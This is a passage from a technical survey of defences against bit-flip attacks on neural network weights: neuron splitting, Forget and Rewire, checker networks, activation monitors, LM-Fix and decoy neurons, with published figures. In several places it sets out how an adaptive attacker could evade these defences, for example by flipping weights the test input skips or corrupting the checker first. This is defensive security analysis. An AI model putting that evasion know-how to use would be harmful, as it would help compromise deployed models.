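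Replacing a neuron that has *a* incoming and *c* outgoing weights with *m* copies adds (*m* − 1)(*a* + *c*) weights and *m* − 1 biases. If the neuron has 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, a second copy adds 1,024 weights, or about a kilobyte at one byte per weight. Doubling 100 such neurons adds about 100 kilobytes, and the extra arithmetic grows in the same proportion.

### Splitting every neuron

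If the defender splits all the hidden neurons, every weight that leaves a hidden layer shrinks by the same factor, and so does the step size. The stored integers stay the same. The results differ by layer:

| Weights | Number of weights | Damage from one flip |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | m times as many | 1/m |
| Between two hidden layers | m² times as many | 1/m² |
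| From the last hidden layer to the output | m times as many | 1/m |

The damage figures assume that neurons respond in proportion to small changes. Between hidden layers, a flip does 1/m² as much damage as before, because the smaller step size and the healthy copies of the receiving neuron each reduce it by a factor of m. With m = 2, these layers take four times as much memory, and an attacker needs four flips to match the effect of one original flip.

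This is an upper limit on how many extra flips the defence forces an attacker to make. Repeating each original flip in every copy always works, but a new search may find an attack that needs fewer flips. The smaller gain in the last layer also matters, because the T-BFA attack makes nearly all its flips there.

The gain is smaller against random errors. With four times as many bits, there are four times as many flips, each a quarter as harmful. The random disturbances partly cancel, so their combined effect falls by about half.

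The smaller step size, or scale, is a stored number that an attacker can change. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* describes Flip-S, an attack that flips bits in the scales of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. Flip-S keeps its flips at least 4 kilobytes apart, which fits the limit of one flip per memory page. With 50 flips, it achieved its targeted misclassification in over 90% of cases on all five models tested, and it needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. Splitting a neuron can't stop this attack, because one scale multiplies the weights of all the copies.

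### Early work on replicated neurons

Researchers studied this kind of redundancy long before bit-flip attacks. *Analysis of Neural Networks with Redundancy* (Izui and Pentland, 1990) analysed networks with duplicated neurons. Chu and Wah presented *Fault tolerant neural networks with hybrid redundancy* the same year.

This early literature often dealt with failures of whole neurons. In *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, Clay and Sequin (1991) considered analogue circuits, where a failed neuron may output one of the power supply voltages, which can do far more damage than outputting nothing. To limit this damage, they used many more hidden neurons and restricted how much each one could contribute.

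A small calculation shows how many copies such a fault requires. Suppose a neuron outputs either +1 or −1 and contributes v to the next sum. If it sticks at the wrong value, the contribution becomes −v. With m copies, one of which is stuck, it becomes

((m − 1)/m)v − (1/m)v = ((m − 2)/m)v

Suppose a neuron's contribution v is split equally among copies and an attack flips the sign of one copy's share. With two copies, the shares cancel out, while three copies leave v/3, which has the right sign. Protecting the sign of one neuron's contribution therefore takes as many copies as triple modular redundancy, but the addition in the next neuron replaces the voter.

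A remaining error of this size disappears only if the output has some tolerance. Xu, Hu and Gao (2000), in *Hidden-layer neuron redundancy-analysis and application in MLP´s fault tolerance*, report that redundant hidden neurons can make a classification network tolerate any single fault. This works only if the output neurons apply a hard threshold, so that a slightly wrong sum still gives exactly the right answer. The guarantee covers only one fault at a time, so it does not hold against an attacker who can make 13 flips.

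This work on stuck neurons also supports splitting a neuron to protect against flips in its incoming weights, since such a flip also makes one copy produce a wrong output. However, a stuck neuron's error can't exceed the supply voltage. Many modern neurons have no upper limit on their output, so a flipped incoming weight and a large input can produce a much larger error.

### Forget and Rewire

*Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to transformers. It adds no neurons and instead reuses connections that contribute almost nothing. Its algorithm works in rounds.

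1. The defender runs a batch of inputs, computes the gradient for each weight and picks the one with the largest. Call it W₁, and the activation (neuron output) that it multiplies X₁.
2. In the same layer, the defender looks for a "dead" neuron, whose output stays close to zero throughout the batch.
3. The defender disconnects that neuron's output from the connection and overwrites the connection's weight with a copy of W₁. This is the "forget" step.
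4. The layer now sends X₁/2 through each of the two weights. This is the "rewire" step.

The total contribution is still W₁X₁/2 + W₁X₁/2 = W₁X₁. The defender then recomputes the gradients and repeats the process until either a simulated attack needs enough bit flips or the network loses too much accuracy.

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 3, 0 and 2. The gradients of its three weights are proportional to these activations, so the first weight looks most important. After rewiring, the activations are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the third weight now looks most important. A gradient-guided search therefore starts with a weight that originally mattered less.

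Forget and Rewire also avoids the problem with outgoing weights. The layer divides the activation and keeps the weight at full size, so a flip in either copy is multiplied by half the activation and does half the damage, with no change in step size. The defender can divide the activation further by using several dead connections for one important weight.

The main tests used three small vision transformers, a standard vision transformer with 86.6 million weights, and BERT-large, a language model with 334 million. The costs were as follows:

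| Model and data | Change in accuracy (points) | Added size | Added time per answer | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, handwritten digits | −0.10 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9 hours |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | −1.14 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 22 hours |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-100 | −1.35 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 65 hours |
| Standard vision transformer, ImageNet | −1.97 | 9.3% | 2.5% | 184 hours |
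| BERT-large, Yelp reviews | −1.82 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 237 hours |

The method doesn't retrain the network, but preparing a model the size of BERT-large takes nearly ten days, which is a serious obstacle to using it on models with billions of weights. Nazari and colleagues also say such models would need a faster implementation to keep the added time per answer acceptable. Heavy rewiring made the small transformers easier to fool with slightly altered images.

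### Attackers who know about the rewiring

Nazari and colleagues call their attackers basic, expert and oracle, but define these terms differently from Liu and colleagues. Their basic attacker doesn't know about the defence, has no gradients from the deployed model and plans the attack using an equivalent unprotected model. The expert knows about the defence and can compute gradients on the protected model. The oracle also knows which connections the defender rewired.

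They counted how many bit flips it took, with and without the defence, to reduce accuracy by about 32 points on handwritten digits, 36 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Attacker | Flips without defence | Flips with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Basic | 75 | 282 | 3.8 times |
| Handwritten digits | Expert | 38 | 99 | 2.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic | 112 | 371 | 3.3 times |
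| CIFAR-10 | Expert | 86 | 210 | 2.4 times |
| CIFAR-100 | Basic | 108 | 562 | 5.2 times |
| CIFAR-100 | Expert | 89 | 370 | 4.2 times |

To reach a smaller goal of a 10% loss of accuracy, the oracle attacker needed only 1.68 times as many flips as on an unprotected model. The scheme selected 15% of each layer's weights and used a division factor of 5, so at least five connections shared the work of each important weight. If the attacker had needed to flip every copy, the count would have risen at least fivefold. The attacker evidently damaged only some of the copies or used weights that the scheme had not spread.

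An expert could probably learn what an oracle knows without stealing the secret configuration. The rewired connections contain exact copies of important weights, and two 32-bit weights feeding the same neuron would seldom be identical by chance. If the original model is public, the attacker can also compare the two versions to see which weights changed. Copies would be harder to spot among 8-bit weights, because a neuron with hundreds of inputs already has many repeated values. Nazari and colleagues did not test either method, but because they might work, 1.68 is a more realistic estimate than the higher figures when the attacker can read the deployed weights.

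Weight Reconstruction, an earlier defence by Li and colleagues, spreads the effect of a flipped weight over other weights after the flip has occurred. How well it works can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Tol and colleagues tested it with a backdoor attack on ResNet-32. When the attacker planned the flips on the undefended network, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 91.46% to 32.89%. The success rate was 94.04%, with test accuracy still at 89.51%, when the attacker planned them on the defended network.

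The number format also limits Forget and Rewire. Nazari and colleagues describe weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which flipping one exponent bit can make a weight so large that dividing the activation by two or five makes no practical difference. They exclude such flips because the model then produces invalid numbers, which an operator would notice quickly. This exclusion is reasonable if the attacker wants to stay hidden, but an attacker who only wants to stop the service can still use these flips.

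They also leave gradient-free attacks to future work. Deep Neural Lesion, which chooses weights by magnitude, would be a natural test. Rewiring copies the large weights without shrinking them, so a magnitude ranking would still find them, although flipping each one would do less damage.

### Are wider networks harder to break?

Splitting every neuron in two doubles a network's width and reduces the harm each flip does. An ordinary network of the same width may not have this advantage, because its weights come from training, and the usual training goal does not require its neurons to share work evenly. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka argue in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* that surplus neurons give a network the potential to tolerate faults, but that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients for training, is not designed to develop that potential.

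A defender with room for more neurons can therefore train a minimal network and replicate it up to the desired size, or start with the larger network and change the training algorithm so that the network learns to tolerate faults. Phatak and Tchernev (2002), in *Synthesis of fault tolerant neural networks*, compared a range of strategies between these two extremes.

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of widths. It introduced TA-LBF, an attack on a single chosen image, which needed more bit flips against ResNets of twice the usual width than against the standard versions. Piece-wise clustering, a training method that pushes each layer's weights towards two typical values, increased the number of flips by more than the extra width did. Widening a network therefore seems to help, but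 a defender may get more protection by changing how the network learns.

Comparisons between different architectures are harder to interpret. Ruining ResNet-50 took slightly fewer bit flips than ruining the smaller ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 is also deeper and uses a different type of block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Without protection, the three small transformers in the Forget and Rewire tests needed 13, 15 and 19 flips for a 10% loss of accuracy. The largest is six times the size of the smallest, but it also has more layers and classifies different images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of surplus connections. Nazari and colleagues provide a better test by pruning, or removing, 20% of the connections from the same models. This lowered the counts to 11, 14 and 17, an average drop of about 11%. The standard deviations were 2 to 7 flips, so the drop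 is small compared with the variation between trials.

The super weights in language models and the rare collapses in *Rotated Robustness* suggest that size alone is not reliable protection against bit flips. Extra neurons help only if they take over work from the most important weights, and ordinary training can leave that work concentrated in a few weights.

The benefit of widening a network also depends on which layers the attacker targets. *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* found that damaging flips were concentrated in the final classification layer and in the multilayer perceptrons (the parts that process each image patch separately) of the first and last few blocks. Widening the middle blocks would add many weights without spreading the work that those flips disrupt.

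A larger network also gives a Rowhammer attacker more bits to choose from. On the median memory module described earlier, with 33 flippable bits per million, an 8-bit ResNet-18 would contain about 3,100 flippable bits. A version twice as wide, with roughly four times as many weights, would contain about 12,300.

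## Small checker networks

Splitting neurons makes a bit flip less harmful but doesn't alert the operator to it. A second network can provide that warning by checking the first one's answers. An identical copy would work but would double the computation. A checker network can be a hundred times smaller than the task network because it only has to give the same answer most of the time.

The idea of a small checker comes from processor design, where a simple core can check the results of a complex one. *DeepDyve*, published by Yu Li, Min Li and colleagues in 2020, applied this idea to neural networks that classify images.

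### Two networks and a comparator

The system handles each input in three steps.

1. It runs the input through both the task network and the checker network.
2. A comparator looks at the two answers. If they name the same class, the system outputs it.
3. If they differ, the task network runs again on the same input, and the system accepts the new answer whether or not the checker agrees with it.

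The output always comes from the task network, so a mistake by the checker costs time but never changes an answer. The average added computation is

overhead = (checker's arithmetic ÷ task network's arithmetic) + share of inputs on which they disagree

Li and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical checkers for a task network that is almost always right. A checker with 1% of the task network's size and 80% accuracy has an overhead of 1% + 20% = 21%. With 5% of the size and 92% accuracy, the overhead is 13%, and with 10% and 94%, it is 16%. The smallest checker has the highest overhead because it causes the most reruns.

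These figures are averages. A disagreement roughly doubles the time for that input, so a system with a strict deadline, such as a car's camera, must allow time for two runs on every image.

### Training the checker to make the same mistakes

A checker that is more accurate than the task network can cause unnecessary reruns. Suppose the undamaged task network mistakes a certain cat for a dog. If the checker answers "cat", the task network runs again and repeats its mistake. The checker should therefore answer "dog" as well.

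Li and colleagues train the checker by knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a large network's outputs. The task network's score zᵢ for each class becomes a probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a "temperature". Take scores of 6 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. At T = 4 they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, which tells the checker much more about how the task network ranks the classes it didn't choose.

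The training loss has two parts:

loss = λT² × (mismatch with the task network's softened probabilities) + (1 − λ) × (mismatch with the true label)

The first part rewards agreement and the second rewards accuracy. The defender sets the balance with λ.

Agreement on the training images is a poor predictor of agreement in use. It was almost 100% on all four datasets Li and colleagues tested, but on new images agreement ranged from 98.75% for German traffic signs to 75.82% for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

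### How small to make it

The checker has the same architecture as the task network but fewer channels. A width multiplier α scales the number of channels in each layer, so α = 0.1 reduces 100 channels to 10. A layer's arithmetic is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. Both are multiplied by α, so the checker needs about α² times as much arithmetic as the task network.

Accuracy falls slowly at first as the network shrinks. In one test on traffic signs, a ResNet-10 at α = 0.3 used a tenth of the full version's memory and was 95.75% accurate, compared with 97.54% for the full version.

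If f(α) is the share of inputs on which the two networks agree, the overhead is

O(α) = α² + 1 − f(α)

Li and colleagues train several checkers of different widths, measure their agreement with the task network, and fit the curve f(α) = b − a/α, where a and b are positive constants. This gives

O(α) = α² + 1 − b + a/α

The slope, 2α − a/α², is zero when α³ = a/2, so the best width is

α = (a/2)^(1/3)

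The second derivative, 2 + 2a/α³, is positive, which confirms that this is a minimum.

For CIFAR-10, the fitted values are a = 0.003 and b = 0.94. The best α is 0.0015^(1/3), or about 0.11, which gives a predicted overhead of 0.013 + 0.06 + 0.026, or about 10%. The measured overhead was 9.18%. Most of the predicted overhead comes from the term 1 − b, the 6% of inputs on which even a much wider checker would disagree.

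The fit is worse for traffic signs. The published values a = 0.007 and b = 1.0 give an overhead of 6.9%, but the measured overhead was 2.68%. The formula seems more useful for choosing a width than for predicting the overhead.

Subtracting the disagreement rate from the measured overhead shows how much of it comes from the checker itself:

| Dataset | Classes | Overhead from reruns | Overhead from running the checker | Total |
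|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1.25% | 1.43% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.38% | 0.80% | 9.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 24.18% | 3.30% | 27.48% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 20.81% | 16.10% | 36.91% |

The percentages also depend on the task network being very large. For CIFAR-10, the task network was a ResNet-152 with 58 million weights. If the checker's memory shrinks as much as its arithmetic, it has about 470,000 weights. That is more than a ResNet-20, which reaches over 91% accuracy on the same images. An operator who already runs a small network would save much less by checking it with a smaller one.

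### Merging classes that are easy to confuse

The defender can avoid some reruns by giving the checker an easier task. If cats and dogs cause many disagreements, the checker can learn a single class, "pet", and the comparator accepts either label as a match. But the system no longer detects a fault that changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

Li and colleagues choose which classes to merge by injecting random faults and counting how often the network's output changes from each class to each other class. They weight each count by how harmful that mistake would be, since reading a stop sign as a yield sign, for example, is worse than the reverse. Their algorithm then merges the two classes with the least risk between them, breaks ties in favour of the pair that causes more disagreements, and repeats. The defender tests the resulting groupings with further fault injections and picks one.

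When all mistakes count equally, merging classes saves almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the overhead from 9.18% to 9.11%. This is probably because the pairs of classes that the checker confuses are also the pairs that faults make the main network confuse. Cats and dogs had the highest fault risk of any pair in three architectures, so merging them would lose the most coverage.

Merging reduces overhead more if the operator cares less about some classes. When mistakes involving the quarter of classes with the lowest precision counted a hundredth as much as other mistakes, the CIFAR-10 overhead fell to 6.88%, while weighted coverage dropped only from 86.94% to 86.12%.

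An attacker who knows which classes the checker merges can use *T-BFA* to make the main network misclassify inputs from one class as another in the same merged group, and the comparator will not detect the error.

### Coverage, and the headline figure

Li and colleagues tested the scheme with random flips and with progressive bit search, on task networks with 8-bit weights. With all mistakes weighted equally, the results were as follows:

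| Dataset | Coverage, random flips | Coverage, progressive bit search | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 94.93% | 99.21% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.94% | 97.85% | 9.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.79% | 99.63% | 27.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 82.98% | 99.98% | 36.84% |

The paper isn't consistent about random flips. Another of its tables gives 98.15% for traffic signs, 74.33% for CIFAR-100 and 78.02% for Tiny-ImageNet.

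Deliberate attacks are easier to catch than chance errors. When a random flip changes an answer, the image was probably already hard to classify, so the checker is also likely to get it wrong, sometimes in the same way. Progressive bit search also causes errors on easy images, which the checker nearly always classifies correctly. Li and colleagues found that the attack also causes larger changes to the values inside the network. The high coverage therefore applies to attacks that make the network fail broadly, and it may be lower for a targeted attack that changes only a few answers.

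The paper's headline claim is a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation. The traffic-sign results are better than this, while CIFAR-10 reaches it only against progressive bit search. CIFAR-100 comes close in a separate experiment, with 90.66% coverage of random faults at 9.88% overhead. In that experiment, however, the comparator ignored the three quarters of classes with the lowest precision. This can be sensible if the operator never relies on those classes, but it makes the result much narrower than the headline claim.

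A checker has a clear advantage over a simpler detector that raises an alarm when a value inside the network goes more than 10% beyond its usual range. On traffic signs, this threshold test caught 3.15% of the failures from random flips and 0.12% of those from progressive bit search. In an 8-bit network, a flip can change the network's answer without producing any unusually large value.

### When the fault is still there on the second run

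The scheme works only if the second run is free of the fault, and Li and colleagues assume that the same transient fault does not occur in two consecutive runs. They argue that an attacker has no time to repeat a Rowhammer attack because it takes minutes to prepare.

The attacker doesn't need to repeat the attack. Rowhammer flips persist, so the second run gives the same wrong answer, which the system then accepts. At 97.85% coverage on CIFAR-10, the comparator would detect almost every wrong answer, but the system would output it anyway. The task network would also run twice on most inputs, so the attack would nearly double the computation as well as ruin accuracy.

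The assumption is reasonable for faults in arithmetic, and for flips in a chip's temporary buffers if the chip fetches the weights again before the second run, so recomputation works for these faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) uses it in language model training, where two checks look for corrupted values and replay a suspicious step before it can alter the weights. The checks caught 71% of the injected faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

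If bits flip in stored weights, the system has to restore the weights before it reruns the input. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) recommends this order for its own checker. Recovery becomes slow if normal disagreements also trigger it. The ResNet-152 in the CIFAR-10 test takes up 58 megabytes, so reloading it from a disk that reads 1,000 megabytes per second takes 58 milliseconds. With 8.38% disagreement, the system would reload the network once every 12 images on average, and once every four on CIFAR-100.

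The operator could first test whether any weight has changed, for example with parity bits like those of Rahaman and colleagues, which detect any single flip in a block of weights. But an operator who can check the weights directly has less need of a second network to detect problems.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Even if rerunning doesn't help, the operator can see from a jump in the disagreement rate that something has happened. On CIFAR-10 the two networks normally disagree on 8.38% of images. If an attack reduces the task network to guessing, they disagree on about 90%.

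Suppose the system raises an alarm when at least 10 of the last 20 images cause a disagreement. If the images are independent, a healthy system has about a one-in-700,000 chance of a false alarm in any set of 20, and a ruined one will almost certainly trigger the alarm. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because an object that confuses the checker may stay in view for seconds, so a camera system would need a longer window.

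Targeted attacks are much harder to detect from the overall disagreement rate. If an attack on CIFAR-100 redirects one of the 100 classes and the checker disagrees every time, the rate rises from 24.18% to 24.94%. The system would need to process about 29,000 images for that difference to reach three standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the attack instead redirected one of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the rate would rise from 1.25% to about 3.5%, and roughly 200 images would be enough. A checker's value as an alarm therefore depends heavily on how often it agrees with the task network when nothing is wrong.

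The operator could do better by keeping a separate count for every pair of answers. In *T-BFA*'s attack on pictures of hens, the count for "task network outputs goose, checker outputs hen" would rise sharply even though the overall disagreement rate barely moved. A backdoor would still be hard to detect this way, because the few inputs containing the attacker's pattern might add only one or two disagreements to thousands of harmless ones.

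### Attacking the checker as well

If the attacker makes both networks give the same wrong answer, the comparator accepts it. Li and colleagues consider this impractical, because injecting precise faults into two networks at once is very hard. For random faults, they calculate the chance of a matching answer as

P = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the damaged task network and the damaged checker output class i. This gives 8.9% for CIFAR-10, 2.77% for traffic signs, 0.87% for CIFAR-100 and 0.49% for Tiny-ImageNet.

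The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. He can run a targeted search on each network with the same goal, such as making it classify hens as "goose". Flips in memory persist, so he can corrupt the checker first, which changes none of the system's answers, and the task network later. He needs enough flips for both networks. Judging by the flip counts given earlier, ruining a small network takes roughly as many flips as ruining a large one, so adding the checker probably about doubles the total.

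An untargeted attack on both networks is more likely to be noticed, because the damaged networks' outputs may hardly ever match, as in the CoarseHammer test described earlier.

An attacker can also flip bits in the checker alone to slow the system down. If the checker guesses at random on CIFAR-10, the task network has to run twice on about 90% of images. An operator who sees constant false alarms may well switch the checker off, leaving the task network unchecked.

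Li and colleagues suggest placing the checker in a secure enclave, a form of protected memory. By the estimate above, the CIFAR-10 checker takes up about half a megabyte, which is easy to protect. The Tiny-ImageNet checker must run on every input and needs 16% of its task network's arithmetic, which suggests a size of about 20 megabytes. The comparator and the code that handles disagreements need protection too.

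Protecting the checker doesn't stop every attack. An attacker who has copies of both networks can look for inputs that the checker already gets wrong, then flip bits in the task network until it makes the same mistake on one of them. He could probably do this with TA-LBF, which targets a single chosen image, since the checker gets about one CIFAR-10 image in twelve wrong. Li and colleagues consider a similar attack but think the attacker would have to recognise such inputs as they arrive and inject the fault before the network finishes. If the flips are persistent, he can find the input and inject the fault in advance.

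### Monitors that don't see the input

A checker that classifies images has to repeat much of the task network's work. Several later designs avoid this by checking only what the task network produces.

The checker by Cano-Páez and colleagues reads the task network's output scores and estimates whether a fault has caused a wrong answer. In their example, a damaged network classifies a handwritten 5 as a 7. The class "6" normally gets the lowest score for a real 7, but here it gets one of the highest, and the pattern of scores still looks like that of a 5.

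They trained the checker on scores from undamaged networks and from networks with one randomly flipped bit. For the two ImageNet classifiers, the checker has layers of 1,000, 250, 100 and 1 neurons. They report that it increased the number of parameters by 0.32% to 1.13% across five classifiers. It detected 91.5% to 95.4% of the wrong answers caused by single flips and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12.0% of correct answers.

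The real false-alarm rate is probably higher. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained and cross-validated their checker only on images that the undamaged network classified correctly, but ResNet-50 gets about 19% of ImageNet images wrong even when undamaged, and some of its scores for those images will look unusual too. They also tested only random errors, not attacks. An adaptive attacker could include the checker in the search for bits to flip and keep only flips that turn a 5 into a convincing 7. Because this checker does not take the image as input, it has no independent evidence that the digit was a 5.

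Another approach uses the task network's own inner layers. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, record what each layer's outputs typically look like for each class. During deployment, the system finds the class that each selected layer's outputs most resemble and raises an alarm if most of these classes differ from the final answer. It flagged 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of right ones.

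Those were ordinary mistakes, and Xiao and colleagues did not test bit flips. The method might work against *T-BFA*, which makes nearly all its flips in the final layer and so leaves the earlier layers intact. A flip near the input would be harder to detect, since it corrupts most of the layers that vote.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) also places a tiny network beside the task network, but this one monitors the task network's activity instead of classifying inputs. Counters built into the chip summarise the activity in each layer, including the share of outputs near zero, how widely the values spread and how far they have drifted from a stored reference. The tiny network, which has layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, then checks whether the pattern is normal.

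In tests on three ImageNet classifiers, the system detected progressive bit search 95% to 96% of the time. For floating-point weights, the detection rate was 95% to 98% for exponent bits, 90% to 93% for sign bits and 70% to 75% for fraction bits, where flips usually do the least damage. The rate was still at least 93.8% against attackers who chose their flips to keep the monitored statistics close to normal.

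These figures warrant caution because the detection results come from a larger set of classifiers running in software, while the overhead figures come from a design for the tiny on-chip network, so the two haven't been measured on the same system. The network's loss is also among the most informative signals, but computing it normally requires the correct answers, which a system in use doesn't have.

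The system added 3.4% to 3.9% to chip area, about 2.5% to energy use and 9% to 12% to running time. With only 20 counters, it added 6.3% to running time and detected 93.6% of attacks.

The case for protected memory is stronger here than for an image-classifying checker, because all of the monitor's data fits in a few kilobytes of on-chip registers and memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that keeping three copies of the tiny network would add less than 4% to the area of even the smallest accelerator they considered.

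After an alarm, the system looks for the layers whose statistics have shifted most and resets their extreme weights to the layer's average. This deals with persistent faults without needing a clean copy of the weights, but it doesn't recover the original values. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to its original 75.3%. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are confusing. Two tables start from 29.3% accuracy after 100 sign flips, but accuracy recovers to 46.9% in one and to 94.1% in the other, which is higher than the undamaged network's 93.1%.

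Language models recovered much less. LLaMA-3.2-1B rose from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack, and BERT-Large rose from 1.25% to 9%, compared with 91% before the attack. Detection was also weaker, at 74% for BERT-Large. For such models, the monitor is mainly useful for signaling when to reload the weights from a clean copy.

### Comparing free-form text

*DeepDyve*'s comparator needs answers that clearly match or differ. Two language models rarely produce identical text, even when both are right. One may answer "Paris" and the other "The capital is Paris", and a word-by-word comparison would raise a false alarm. Judging whether two texts mean the same thing takes another language model, which adds computation and makes its own errors.

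The checker could instead predict each next token from the text that the task model has written so far. Each prediction either matches the task model's token or doesn't, but if the two models agreed on 90% of tokens, a 200-token answer would contain about 20 mismatches even without a fault. *TFL* makes the problem worse. Its bit flips steer a model towards false answers that the attacker chose but leave its other answers mostly unaffected, so the overall mismatch rate would hardly change.

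*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) avoids the comparison problem by not using a second model. It runs a fixed test input through the language model, generates one token, and compares the numbers in the final layer with values stored when the model was known to be intact. The calculation is deterministic, so any difference indicates a fault. By default, the system runs this check after every prompt, before the user sees the response.

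A longer test input reveals more flips. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a one-token test detected 18.9% of random single flips, a 200-token test 93.6% and a 1,000-token test 98.1%. These tests increased the time by 0.5%, 4.0% and 17.0%, respectively. Across ten models, the 200-token test detected 91.1% to 99.8% of single flips and increased the time by 1.0% to 7.7%. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The test also detected every PrisonBreak attack tried on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

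The system then repairs the weights, which *DeepDyve* does not do, before rerunning the prompt. It tests each layer to find the damaged ones, identifies the rows and columns of weights that give wrong results, and solves a set of linear equations to recover the exact original values. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and the data stored for this adds 1.9% to 5% to the model's memory use. The reference for detection alone takes up less than a kilobyte, so it would fit in almost any protected memory.

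An attacker who knows the test input could try to flip weights that the test doesn't use. The model has a separate row of embedding weights for each token in its vocabulary, so a flip in the row for a token missing from the test input doesn't affect the test, unless the model also uses those rows to produce its output. In a mixture-of-experts model, the attacker could also target experts that process none of the test's tokens. Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test this attack. Changing the test input regularly and keeping it secret would make the attack harder, but each new input needs its own reference values from an intact model.

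## Decoy neurons

The checks described so far look for damage that could be anywhere among millions of weights. Decoy neurons are meant to make the attacker's targets predictable, so that the defender can watch only those weights. The defender alters a few neurons so that their outgoing weights look like the best ones to attack, checks those weights constantly, and keeps a clean copy of them in protected memory.

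Security engineers call such a trap a honeypot, a term they also use for computers set up to attract intruders. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used honeypots to catch inputs that an attacker has altered to fool an undamaged network. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to flipped weights in NeuroPots, and they call the altered neurons honey neurons. They created new weak points because their three attacks on ResNet-20 suggested that natural ones are hard to predict.

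### How a decoy attracts flips

A decoy attracts progressive bit search only if its outgoing weights have large gradients. Each gradient is the neuron's output times an error signal from the next layer. That signal is a sum of positive and negative terms, so the defender has no simple way to make it larger. Raising the neuron's output is easier and enlarges the gradients of all its outgoing weights.

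A larger output would normally change the network's answers. To prevent this, the defender multiplies the output o by a factor γ greater than 1 and divides each outgoing weight w by γ. The next neuron still receives

(w/γ) × (γo) = wo

If a bit flip then changes the stored weight by Δ, the next neuron receives

(w/γ + Δ) × γo = wo + γΔo

The same flip after an ordinary neuron would cause an error of Δo, so the decoy makes it γ times as large.

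For an example with γ = 2, take a layer with scale 0.01 and an error signal of 0.1:

| | Ordinary neuron | Decoy neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Outgoing weight (stored integer) | 0.40 (40) | 0.20 (20) |
| Contribution to the next neuron | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient for the weight | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight after a top-bit flip | −0.88 (−88) | −1.08 (−108) |
| Contribution after the flip | −1.32 | −3.24 |
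| Change caused by the flip | −1.92 | −3.84 |

The search is more likely to select the decoy at both stages. The decoy's larger gradient makes it more likely to be the layer's candidate, and when the attacker tries the flip, the larger error usually raises the loss more.

Only a decoy neuron's outgoing weights act as bait. If a flip in an incoming weight changes the neuron's original output by δ, the next layer receives an error of (w/γ) × γδ = wδ, the same as it would without the decoy.

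### Placing and embedding the decoys

Liu and colleagues choose the decoys at random and also vary how many there are and how active they were originally. Choosing only the most active neurons would take advantage of their already large gradients, but an attacker who guessed this could avoid them. Liu and colleagues exclude dead neurons, because multiplying an output of zero has no effect.

In a convolutional layer, the decoy is a whole feature map. Its outgoing weights are spread across memory because every filter in the next layer has a small grid of weights for that map. For example, a layer with 256 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of 64 input maps, fills 36 pages of 4 kilobytes at one byte per weight. A single decoy map accounts for 2,304 of those weights, or about 64 on every page, so an attacker limited to one flip per page will find decoy weights on every page.

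The defender can embed the decoys in two ways. The one-shot method applies the multiplication and division directly to a trained network and needs only a small amount of test data. Its main drawback is rounding. With γ = 2, a stored weight of 5 should become 2.5, which an 8-bit integer can't represent. With γ = 3, a stored weight of 1 rounds to 0 and the connection disappears.

The retraining method fine-tunes the network, often for only a few passes through the training data, with the loss

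task loss + α × (mean squared gap between the decoys' outputs and their targets)

where each target is γ times the decoy's original output. The first term keeps the answers accurate while the second pushes the decoys' outputs up. Liu and colleagues suggest a small α, such as 0.01, because the gap is very large at first. Unlike the one-shot method, retraining cannot turn the network's inputs into decoys, since no change to the weights makes a pixel brighter.

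A large γ attracts more flips, but it also puts every decoy among the most active neurons, where an attacker may look for them. Liu and colleagues recommend starting at about 4 and lowering γ until some decoys drop from the top of the ranking and the accuracy loss is acceptable. Their final values were γ = 3 for four of their six networks, 2 for AlexNet and 1.1 for MobileNet-V2.

### Detecting and undoing the flips

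The system checks the decoys' outgoing weights as it runs the network. For each small grid of weights, it compares the current sum with a stored one. If nine weights add up to 41 and a top-bit flip turns a 5 into −123, the sum becomes −87 and the system raises an alarm. The chip can compute these sums with its ordinary convolution circuits by setting the decoy map to 1 and all other maps to 0, so that the layer outputs the sum of the decoy's weights.

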